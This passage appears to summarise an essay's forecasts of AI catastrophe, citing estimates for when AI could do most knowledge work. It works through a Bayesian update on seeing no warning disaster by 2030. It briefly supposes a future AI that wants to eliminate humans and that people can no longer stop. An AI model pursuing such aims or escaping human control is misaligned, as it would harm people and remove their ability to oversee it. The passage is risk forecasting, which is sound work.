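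Even if no AI disaster has happened by 2030, a catastrophe could still come later. Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge work a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, and then a 50% chance that within another ten years humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance of a frightening but survivable AI disaster before that point at only 50%. If the chance of seeing no such disaster is 50% on the way to catastrophe and 80% otherwise, seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 0.625, which would lower a 20% estimate of catastrophe to about 14%.
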